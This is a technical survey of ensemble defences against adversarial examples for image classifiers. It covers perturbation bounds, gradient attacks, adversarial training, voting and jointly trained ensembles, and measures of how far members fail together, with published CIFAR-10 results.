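# Ensemble defences against adversarial examples and identifying which attack produced an input

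## What adversarial examples are and what an ensemble is asked to do

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. In an example from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a neural network labels a picture "whale", but labels it "turtle" after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. The effect also occurs in malware detection, where a few changes to a malicious file can make a classifier label it harmless.

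An ensemble defence combines several models, called members, in the hope that an alteration that fools one of them will not fool the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, picture each member as having its own region of harmful changes. To fool the ensemble, an attacker needs a change that lies where several of these regions overlap. The extra members help more when the overlap is smaller, but there is no reason to assume in advance that it is small.

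### What the attacker may change

Here, x is the clean input, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label for x + δ, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

The problem is meaningful only if δ is limited. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. They therefore define robustness relative to a set S of allowed perturbations. S is usually defined by a bound on the size of δ, which is measured in at least three ways. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, the l2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes),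 and the l1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.

Take a grey image of three pixels with brightnesses 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and three ways of changing it:

| Perturbation | l-infinity size | l2 size | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+8, −8, +8) | 8 | 13.9 | 24 |
| (+12, −5, 0) | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| (+20, 0, 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the bounds are 8 for l-infinity, 13.5 for l2 and 20 for l1. The first perturbation then satisfies only the l-infinity bound, the second satisfies only the l2 and l1 bounds, and the third satisfies only the l1 bound. Roughly, an l-infinity bound allows a faint change everywhere, an l1 bound allows a large change in a few places, and an l2 bound falls in between.

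The gap is much wider for images with more pixels. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results on ensemble defences, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual l-infinity bound is 8/255, which lets each number move by 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of its range. An attacker who changes every number by the full 8 steps changes the picture by 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 steps in total. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses an l1 bound of 2,000 steps for the same dataset, about a twelfth of that total. But 2,000 steps are enough to move seven of the numbers all the way from 0 to 255, which the l-infinity bound forbids, so a model that is well defended against one of these attackers can have no defence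 against the other.

Some perturbation types are defined by something other than a bound on pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, which barely bothers a viewer but changes a large share of the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the distance measures matches human perception perfectly. The bounds are conventions that let researchers compare results.

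### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if each pixel value moved a little. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker can use. In a score-based attack the model returns its confidence, in a decision-based attack it returns only a label, and in a transfer-based attack the attacker builds a substitute model.

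The stand-in, or surrogate, is a second model that the attacker trains on the same or similar data. The attacker uses white-box methods to compute an adversarial example on the surrogate, then submits it to the real target. This often works because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute transferability to networks behaving almost linearly around an input. Whether a change is harmful then depends on its direction, and a broad range of directions works. Networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, and therefore with similar harmful directions. As a test, they attacked one deep network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and passed the results to a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, they gave the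 same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If this explanation is right, attacks should transfer between ensemble members trained alike on the same data, which weakens the ensemble as a defence.

An attacker facing an ensemble may also know how it combines its members' answers. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence under test is called an adaptive attack, and a serious evaluation has to include one.

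### How attackers compute the change

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. FGSM is fast but crude. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for every ε from 2 to 32, so making ε sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little.

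Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

If a step leaves the allowed set around x, Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the set. x₀ is usually a random point in that set. The l-infinity version uses the sign of the gradient. Under an l2 bound, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, as Tramèr and Boneh describe. Under an l1 bound, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is so slow that they wrote a variant that changes many values at once.

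FGSM and PGD fix the maximum size of the perturbation δ and try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises the size of δ plus a constant times a penalty that reaches zero once the model gives that label. The attack can also be set to require a more confident mistake, which takes a larger change. DeepFool also searches for the smallest change, but it treats the model as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary between two labels, and repeats until the label changes. In the DeepFool paper's tests, its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

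Decision-based attacks need no gradients. The Boundary Attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary towards the clean one, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Later versions use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions at the same distance and picks the one that flips the label, without locating the boundary exactly. A universal attack computes a single perturbation that fools the model on most pictures the attacker adds it to.

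### Adversarial training, robust accuracy and union accuracy

The standard way to harden a single model is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then updates the model on the results. If the true inner maximum were small everywhere, no allowed attack could succeed, but PGD only approximates it. Mądry and colleagues defended the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single pictures. They found that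 the losses it reached were tightly bunched, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

That conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model against gradient-based l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. It seemed to resist the l1 and l2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. The model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient there is zero, so PGD could not use it to find adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, where a defence looks robust because attacks can't find useful gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist.

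Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each of them within the stated bound. Strictly, it refers to the worst perturbation in S for each input. An actual attack might miss that perturbation, so a measured figure is an upper limit. A robust accuracy means very little without the attack, the bound and the attacker's knowledge. For example, in 2017 figures for the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255, the model classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. When the attacker ran the 7-step attack on an independently trained copy and used the resulting pictures against the original model, the figure was 64.2%.

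Union accuracy is the same quantity when the attacker can choose the worst of several perturbation types for each input. Suppose a model withstands l-infinity attacks on 60 of 100 pictures and l1 attacks on 60. Its union accuracy is 60% if these are the same 60 pictures, and 20% if the two sets overlap as little as possible. The average over the two types is 60% in both cases, which is why Tramèr and Boneh regard the average as the wrong measure for security. Their CIFAR-10 model trained only against l-infinity perturbations (at 4/255, half the usual bound) was 71.0% accurate against those, and 16.4% accurate when the attacker could also choose l1.

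### Three classifiers and one attacked picture

Suppose a defender has three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first was adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations within 8/255, the second against l2 perturbations, and the third against l1 perturbations. Each is a specialist, meaning an ensemble member trained against one perturbation type. Given an image that may have been attacked, the defender wants the three models together to predict the correct label and identify the attack, if there was one.

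Those two goals involve three tasks. The first is classification, which means returning the right label for both clean and attacked pictures. The second is detection, which means deciding whether anyone has tampered with a picture, so that the defender can refuse to answer if someone has. The third is attack identification, which means inferring from the picture which attack was used. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a robust classifier can correctly label an attacked picture of a ship without indicating that it was attacked, and a detector can flag the same picture without identifying the ship.

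Pooling the three specialists' predictions is not a safe way to label the picture. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against just one. Those networks had no adversarial training, so the defender's specialists start out more robust. But Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. Under an l1 attack, the l-infinity specialist can assign very high confidence to a wrong label, which may determine the result if the ensemble averages confidences. Identifying the perturbation type is appealing because the defender could then use only the matching specialist.

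"Which attack produced an input" can mean several things. Suppose an attacker runs PGD on the defender's l1 specialist for 20 steps with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. A defender could identify the attack by its perturbation type (l-infinity), its algorithm (PGD), the algorithm's settings (8/255 and 20 steps) or the model on which the attacker computed the perturbation (the l1 specialist). Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, treat the algorithm, settings and model as separate things to recover, and note earlier work that adds the perturbation type. They see identification as an extension of detection, useful for choosing a defence and for finding clues about who is behind an attack and what they want.

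The perturbation type matters most when choosing a specialist, and the algorithm's name doesn't reliably identify it. PGD exists in l-infinity, l2 and l1 versions, and Carlini and Wagner published their attack in several norms, so neither name alone determines which specialist to use. FGSM and PGD under the same l-infinity bound call for the same specialist, so confusing them doesn't affect the label the defender gets. The attack's settings matter when the perturbation is larger than any the specialist was trained on. The attacked model matters more to an investigator, because it may indicate what the attacker had access to.

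Experiments do not always separate the attack algorithm from the norm. Guo and colleagues generated their FGSM and PGD examples under l-infinity and their Carlini-Wagner examples under l2. A classifier that tells PGD from Carlini-Wagner on such data may have learned to recognise the algorithm or only the norm, and its accuracy alone cannot show which.

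## Choosing and training the members

The members of an ensemble can each resist a different perturbation type, as the three specialists do, or they can resist the same type but be trained with different recipes. The defender can also train them all together as parts of one large network. All three approaches take more effort than training one ordinary model, so a defender should compare the ensemble with the best single model the same effort could produce.

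### Why specialists are tempting

Specialists are useful only if no single model can resist every perturbation type as well as each specialist resists its own. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this is true in a simple invented problem. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with a fixed probability. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean +η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is a constant divided by √d. The sum of the weak features predicts the class well, even though each one alone is almost uninformative.

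Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Their sum is then around +200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity bound of 2η can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum from around +200 to around −200 and hardly changes the strong feature. An attacker with an l1 bound of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the l-infinity attack but fails under the l1 attack, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse.

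Any classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, because the attacks can produce the same inputs. A defender could match that bound by always answering +1. The strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.02 both after an l-infinity attack on an input from class +1 and after an l1 attack on an input from class −1. The correct answers are opposite, but a classifier can't distinguish the two cases from the input. An ensemble of specialists is also a classifier, so the bound applies however it chooses which specialist to use.

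Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker bound for l-infinity perturbations combined with rotations and shifts. They point out that their invented data are much simpler than real data. The trade-off also appeared on CIFAR-10 but was far milder. Their model trained only on l-infinity perturbations (at 4/255) was 71.0% accurate against that type, and their model trained only on l1 perturbations was 66.2% accurate against l1. A single model that matched both could have had a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, but the best they trained reached 61.1%. Across their experiments, robustness to several types usually added 5–10% error compared with models trained on one type.

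An attacker can also mix perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with fainter l-infinity noise, so that together they used the budget of a single attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained against both types was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type per picture, and 56.0% accurate against the mixture. Mixing l-infinity and l1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A defender who picks one specialist per picture has no obvious choice for a mixture.

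Training against one type of perturbation can also reduce robustness to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained models on 100 classes of ImageNet against five types: l-infinity, l2, l1, elastic deformations (which shift pixels along a smooth field) and changes to the values that JPEG compression stores. They used a range of sizes for each type, because a comparison at one size can make an attack look stronger than it is. Training against large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against other large elastic deformations and lowered it against the other four types.

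Kang and colleagues found that l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than l-infinity training against l-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against all other attacks. This is some evidence for choosing l2 if a defender can train only one specialist and doesn't know which attack to expect.

### One model trained against several types

The obvious way to train one model against several perturbation types is to run a separate attack for each type on every training picture. Tramèr and Boneh tried a "max" version, which trains on whichever attacked picture has the highest loss, and an "avg" version, which trains on all of them. In both versions, the computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

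Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each iteration, MSD computes an l-infinity step, an l2 step and an l1 step from the current point, and projects each result back into the set allowed by that norm's bound. It keeps the result with the highest loss and starts the next iteration from there. "Max" training runs each attack separately, so it can miss harmful changes that MSD reaches by switching between norms.

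They compared these methods with three specialists on CIFAR-10. Every model was a ResNet-18. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the bounds were 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity specialist | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 specialist | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
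| l1 specialist | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD reached 47.0% union accuracy, 6.4 points more than the best earlier method. It was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD training runs passed 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" settings passed 40%. "Max" beat "avg" on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, so a defender could not know in advance which to use.

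A specialist may not be the best model against the attacks it was trained to resist. The l1 specialist resisted l1 PGD reasonably well but failed against attacks that don't use gradients, so it was worse against l1 attacks overall than the l2 specialist. Assigning l1-perturbed images to it because of its training would have been a bad choice.

Even if the defender always knew the perturbation type and used the most accurate of the table's three specialists against it, union accuracy could not exceed 46.6%, the highest accuracy any of them reaches against l1. That is no better than the single MSD model. A better l1 specialist would raise the limit, but only to 50.7%, the l-infinity specialist's accuracy on its own type. Systems that route inputs to specialists, such as PROTECTOR, could therefore gain only a few points here, and only if they rarely misidentify the type.

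Specialists can also be useful as teachers. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, trained three specialists and a fourth network, the generalist, at the same time. In one version, the generalist sees whichever of the three attacks on a picture gives it the highest loss. If that is attack m, the generalist's loss is

(1 − α) · C(p₀(x′), y) + α · KL(pₘ(x) ‖ p₀(x′))

Here x′ is the attacked picture, and p₀ and pₘ are the class probabilities from the generalist and from the specialist for attack m. C is a classification loss, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The α term trains the generalist to produce probabilities on the attacked picture that are close to the specialist's on the clean one. The specialist gets the clean picture because it might also misclassify an attacked one.

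With the same bounds as in the table, this generalist had a union accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 34.9% for "max" training without teachers. Its advantage over MSD is only one point, or about ten pictures, because Liu and colleagues followed Maini and colleagues' procedure of testing on 1,000 pictures. The generalist was 51.1% accurate against l-infinity, 67.0% against l2 and 54.0% against l1, in each case at least as accurate as the table's specialist in that type. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those specialists had no teachers, and the result doesn't contradict the theorem about the invented problem. But it weakens the case for keeping specialists once training is over.

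Single models have improved since then. *RAMP* (2024) reports a training method that reaches 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Its comparisons include networks larger than a ResNet-18, which may explain part of the gain over 47.0%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the model's weights to an existing multi-norm training method, and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of bounds. Both sets have an l1 bound of 12. One has an l-infinity bound of 2/255 and an l2 bound of 0.5, and the other has looser bounds of 8/255 and 1.5, which make high accuracy much harder to achieve.

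*Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy, so its figures aren't comparable with the union accuracies above.

Training on every attack at every step takes a lot of computation when there are many attack types, and much recent work tries to reduce it. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a common shortcut of fine-tuning an existing model on one attack type at a time. One method picks the type at random with fixed probabilities, and another, E-AT, more often picks the types that the model is currently least robust to.

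Some of the newest results support specialisation within one system. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) builds a set of expert networks and chooses among them according to the input. It reports union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, against 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% against 35.84% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. These gains of three to four points are about as large as the most that perfect routing could have added in the CIFAR-10 table. The low accuracies also show that union robustness is far from solved when there are many classes.

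### Different recipes for one perturbation type

A defender who expects only l-infinity attacks can still vary the training recipe. The three recipes that ensemble studies use most are plain PGD training, TRADES and MART. All three compute an attacked picture x′ for each clean picture x, but they penalise different things. With p for the model's class probabilities and p_y for the probability of the correct class, their losses are:

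- PGD training: −log p_y(x′)
- TRADES: −log p_y(x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))
- MART: −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′)) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

PGD training minimises the classification loss on attacked pictures only. TRADES minimises the classification loss on clean pictures plus a KL term, weighted by β, that penalises differences between the model's probabilities on the clean and attacked versions. MART uses the classification loss on attacked pictures and adds a penalty on the most likely wrong class. It also multiplies the KL term by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label on the clean picture, so that training concentrates on pictures the model is unsure of even when they are clean.

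PGD training, TRADES and MART produce about equally robust models if the attack is strong. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was 49.5% for PGD training, 52.3% for TRADES and 53.5% for MART. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, all three were between 49.5% and 50.0%. Mixing the methods may still help an ensemble if the resulting models fail on different images.

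In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) first tested an ensemble that added up the raw scores of a PGD-trained model, a TRADES model and a MART model. They used CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity bound of 8/255, which their set-up rounds to 0.03. The ensemble was 51.9% accurate under attack, below the 54.9% of the MART model alone. On the attacked images, the TRADES and MART models were right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained model was right only 48.8% of the time, and its confident mistakes pushed the total towards the wrong class.

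A majority vote prevents this because each member gets one vote, however confident it is. With voting, the same three models reached 57.3%. Three TRADES models that differed only in their random starting parameters reached 54.9% under the same attack, less than a percentage point above a single TRADES model, so most of the benefit came from mixing training recipes. Voting isn't always better, though. Three TRADES models reached 56.4% when their scores were added, probably because none was weak enough to spoil the sum.

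Devvrit and colleagues chose ensemble members from a pool of seven models, each trained with a different published method, which gives 35 possible groups of three. Attacking every group would have taken a lot of computation, so they attacked each model separately on its own share of about 4,500 pictures. They then scored each group by counting how many of all the attacked pictures at least two of its members labelled correctly. A group scores higher when its members are robust and when they don't misclassify each other's adversarial examples. The scores agreed moderately with the results of full attacks on the groups (a rank correlation of about 0.5), and the group that did best under full attack was always among the three with the highest scores.

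That best group reached 59.84%. Its strongest member, TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the model's weights during training, reached 57.6% alone, so voting added 2.2 points. The group also included the plain PGD-trained model, the weakest of the seven at 46.9%, so individual robustness alone would have been a poor guide to choosing members. Without TRADES-AWP, the best group reached 59.2%, 4.3 points above the best remaining single model. An ensemble seems to gain less when one member is well ahead of the rest.

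These figures depend heavily on the attack. A vote has no useful gradient, so Devvrit and colleagues had to invent attacks for it. In the strongest one, the attacker finds the member that still gives the right label with the least confidence, takes one small step against that member, and repeats until the majority is wrong. They combined this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but kept only the two based on PGD because the other two succeeded on just one more picture in a sample of 1,000. The combined attack reduced the accuracy of the PGD, TRADES and MART group to 57.3%, while AutoAttack aimed at the summed scores reduced it to 65.2%. Testing only with AutoAttack on the summed scores would have overstated the group's robustness by about eight percentage points.

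The 59.84% is also the best of 35 results, so it is slightly optimistic. In 2020 it was higher than the result for any published model trained without extra data, but single models trained with extra unlabelled images had already passed 59%. A defender with more data could therefore have got similar robustness from one model, using a third of the computation needed to run three.

### Training the members as one model

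In all the ensembles so far, each member learns to resist attacks on itself. The attacker, though, needs to fool the combined answer. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, trained for that attack directly. At each step, they averaged the members' outputs, computed an attack against this average, and updated all the members to lower the average's loss on both clean and attacked pictures. For k members with outputs m₁ to mₖ, the loss is

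L(y, (1/k) Σᵢ mᵢ(x)) + ρ · L(y, (1/k) Σᵢ mᵢ(x′))

where ρ sets the weight of the attacked pictures. The members had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting parameters, with no added loss to push them apart.

The important comparison is between models with roughly the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 500-step attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255. Iterated FGSM is a longer version of the attack used in training, and PGD uses a different update rule.

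| Model | Parameters | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1× | 46% | 44% |
| One larger network | 2× | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | 2× | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks trained jointly | 2× | 55% | 52% |

Two networks trained separately and then averaged were no better under PGD than one network of double the size. Training the two jointly added five points of accuracy. A pair trained without adversarial examples fell to 2% accuracy, so averaging alone provided almost no protection. In an earlier check with 20-step PGD, four jointly trained networks did about as well as two.

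This fits the voting results better than it seems to, because the separately trained pair shared a recipe, and members with a shared recipe also added little in the experiments by Devvrit and colleagues. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a third example, in which eight networks trained separately against l2 attacks with the same recipe were each about 62% robust. A defence that picked one of the eight at random for each input improved on that by less than 3%. None of these experiments settles whether joint training would still beat a vote over networks trained with different recipes, given equal compute.

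Joint training can leave the members unreliable when a defender uses them separately. When Grefenstette and colleagues tested the four members of their ensemble individually, the members were between 49.0% and 79.1% accurate on clean pictures, while the whole ensemble was 87.6% accurate. Under their strongest attack, the members were between 23.7% and 43.9% accurate, and the ensemble was 49.7% accurate. Training optimised only the average of the members' outputs, so it did not push each member to be accurate by itself. The ensemble may do better than its members because members are more confident on the pictures they handle robustly, and so count for more in the average when they are right. Grefenstette and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

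*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) describes a joint training method in which the attack has to fool every member as well as the ensemble's combined answer, and concentrates on the members it has not yet fooled. The resulting members were individually harder to fool than those from ordinary joint PGD training, and fewer perturbations fooled all of them at once. The tests covered an ensemble of three copies of one architecture and an ensemble of three different architectures.

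In the version of mutual adversarial training for a single perturbation type, Liu and colleagues train two networks at once. Each learns from attacks on itself and from the other's predictions on clean images. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, the two networks reached 57.2% and 56.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about seven to eight points above ordinary adversarial training. The advantage shrank to about two points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the PGD figure overstates the gain.

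Each of those figures is for one network answering alone, and the defender can discard the other. Keeping both might help, since they don't fail on exactly the same attacks. Each network was about 63–64% accurate against PGD attacks aimed at the other, compared with 56–57% against attacks aimed at itself. The difference is modest, and an attacker who knows about both networks can attack them together.

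Joint training takes much less compute with a multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network, which is an ensemble inside a single network. During training, it takes several different pictures at once and returns a label for each, so it learns several classifiers that share most of their parameters. To classify one picture, the defender feeds it into every input and averages the outputs. The defender can also train the network adversarially by computing attacks against the averaged output. However, a perturbation that disrupts the shared layers could mislead all the classifiers together, so a MIMO ensemble also needs to be compared with a single network of equal size.

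Grefenstette and colleagues explain that ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains one model on adversarial examples computed against a group of other, already trained models. Despite its name, the method does not produce an ensemble. Because the examples don't depend on the model in training, that model can't lower its loss just by masking its own gradients. The method mostly used single-step attacks and gave strong robustness to black-box attacks at the time, but Devvrit and colleagues note that later black-box attacks with better transferability defeated it.

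## Measuring how far the members fail together

In the voting experiments, three models trained with different recipes gained more from a vote than three trained with the same recipe, probably because they failed on different pictures. A defender who could measure how much models' failures overlap would know which models to combine without attacking every possible ensemble. Several measures exist, but they can rank the same ensembles in opposite orders, and some give good scores to ensembles that are easy to fool.

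### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose an attack fools each of three members on 30% of pictures, and count the vote as wrong whenever at least two members are wrong. If the failures are independent, the vote is wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of pictures. If the members always fail on the same pictures, the vote is wrong on 30%, so the two extra members don't reduce the error. If the members share one outcome on a random half of the pictures and fail independently on the rest, the error is 25.8%, halfway between the two.

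The error can also fall outside that range. Suppose each of three members fails on 30 pictures out of 100. If no picture fools more than one member, the majority vote is always correct. But if every picture that fools any member fools exactly two, the 90 failures fall on 45 pictures, and the vote is wrong on all 45, compared with 30 for each member alone.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove general limits on this error. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models of some kind that perform almost as well as the best one, and they ask what happens when an odd number k of these models vote. Let p be a number below 1/2 that no member's failure rate exceeds. If the members fail independently, the vote's error is at most

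(2 · √(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

With p = 0.3, this limit is 77% for three members, 11% for 25 and 0.02% for 101. It is very loose for small ensembles, since the true figure for three is 21.6%, but it shrinks towards zero as members are added.

It no longer does so if the failures are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one member's failure says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always fail together. In the example where members share an outcome half the time, the correlation is 0.5. If no pair's correlation is larger than ρ in either direction, the error is at most

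p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / ( p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(1/2 − p)² )

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, this upper bound on the error never falls below 34%, however many members vote. The real error may be much lower, but the bound is worse than the 30% error of a single member. With ρ = 0.01, the bound approaches 5% as the ensemble grows, so it is useful only when failures are very nearly independent.

Both results also apply only to ensembles in which every member is right more than half the time under attack. Many of the CIFAR-10 models described so far do not meet this condition, and Maini and colleagues' l1 specialist was almost never right under l-infinity attacks.

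### Why an attacker breaks independence

Independent failures are plausible only if nobody chose the perturbation with all the members in mind. If each of ten possible perturbations of a picture independently fools each member with a probability of 30%, one picked at random fools a three-member majority vote 21.6% of the time. An attacker who can try all ten fools the vote on 1 − 0.784¹⁰ = 91% of pictures. The same attacker would fool a single member on 97%, so voting helps too little to matter much.

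Real attackers search much more efficiently than this. When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, the gradient of the average combines information about all of them, and PGD can follow it towards a perturbation that degrades their predictions together.

Hsu and colleagues accept that attackers may target several models at once, but argue that such attacks take a lot of computation and may not always exist. They also report that a defender using decision trees could still escape such an attack by switching to another tree. Computation is less of an obstacle when attacking neural networks, where targeting three members takes roughly three times as many gradient computations as targeting one.

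### Disagreement and prediction variance

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two members, f and g, give different labels:

D(f, g) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

The bracket is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. On attacked inputs, the error rates of f and g can't differ by more than D. If f mislabels most attacked inputs and g almost always agrees with f, then g must mislabel nearly as many. Some disagreement is therefore necessary for g to do better, but not sufficient, because f and g may give different wrong labels.

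Hsu and colleagues tested whether disagreement between decision trees predicts which trees resist an attack, using six datasets of tabular records, such as credit applications. For each dataset, they attacked the best tree and measured the accuracy of the other trees in its Rashomon set, usually more than 100,000, on the attacked inputs. They measured disagreement on clean inputs because disagreement on attacked inputs changes with every attack. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree tended to be more accurate under attack, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. On the other two, some trees that agreed with the best tree on every clean input still resisted the attack.

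Prediction variance uses the members' probabilities instead of their labels. If fₖ(x) is the probability that member k gives to a class and μ(x) is the mean over N members, the variance is

σ²(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ (fₖ(x) − μ(x))²

Three members that assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct class have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.06. Variance can reveal that a member is close to changing its answer even when all the members predict the same label. Because neither variance nor a comparison of predicted labels uses the correct label, both are easy to compute, but neither can show whether a disagreement is useful.

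### Gradients that point in different directions

Another approach is to compare the directions in which the members are vulnerable. Let ∇Jᵢ be the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, measure the similarity of two members by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

CS(∇Jᵢ, ∇Jⱼ) = ⟨∇Jᵢ, ∇Jⱼ⟩ / (‖∇Jᵢ‖ · ‖∇Jⱼ‖)

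The numerator is the dot product, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. If the attacker takes a small step of length ε along member i's gradient, member j's loss rises by about ε · ‖∇Jⱼ‖ · CS. When the cosine is 1, the step raises j's loss as much as an equal step along j's own gradient would. When it is 0, the step has almost no effect on j's loss, and when it is negative, the step lowers that loss.

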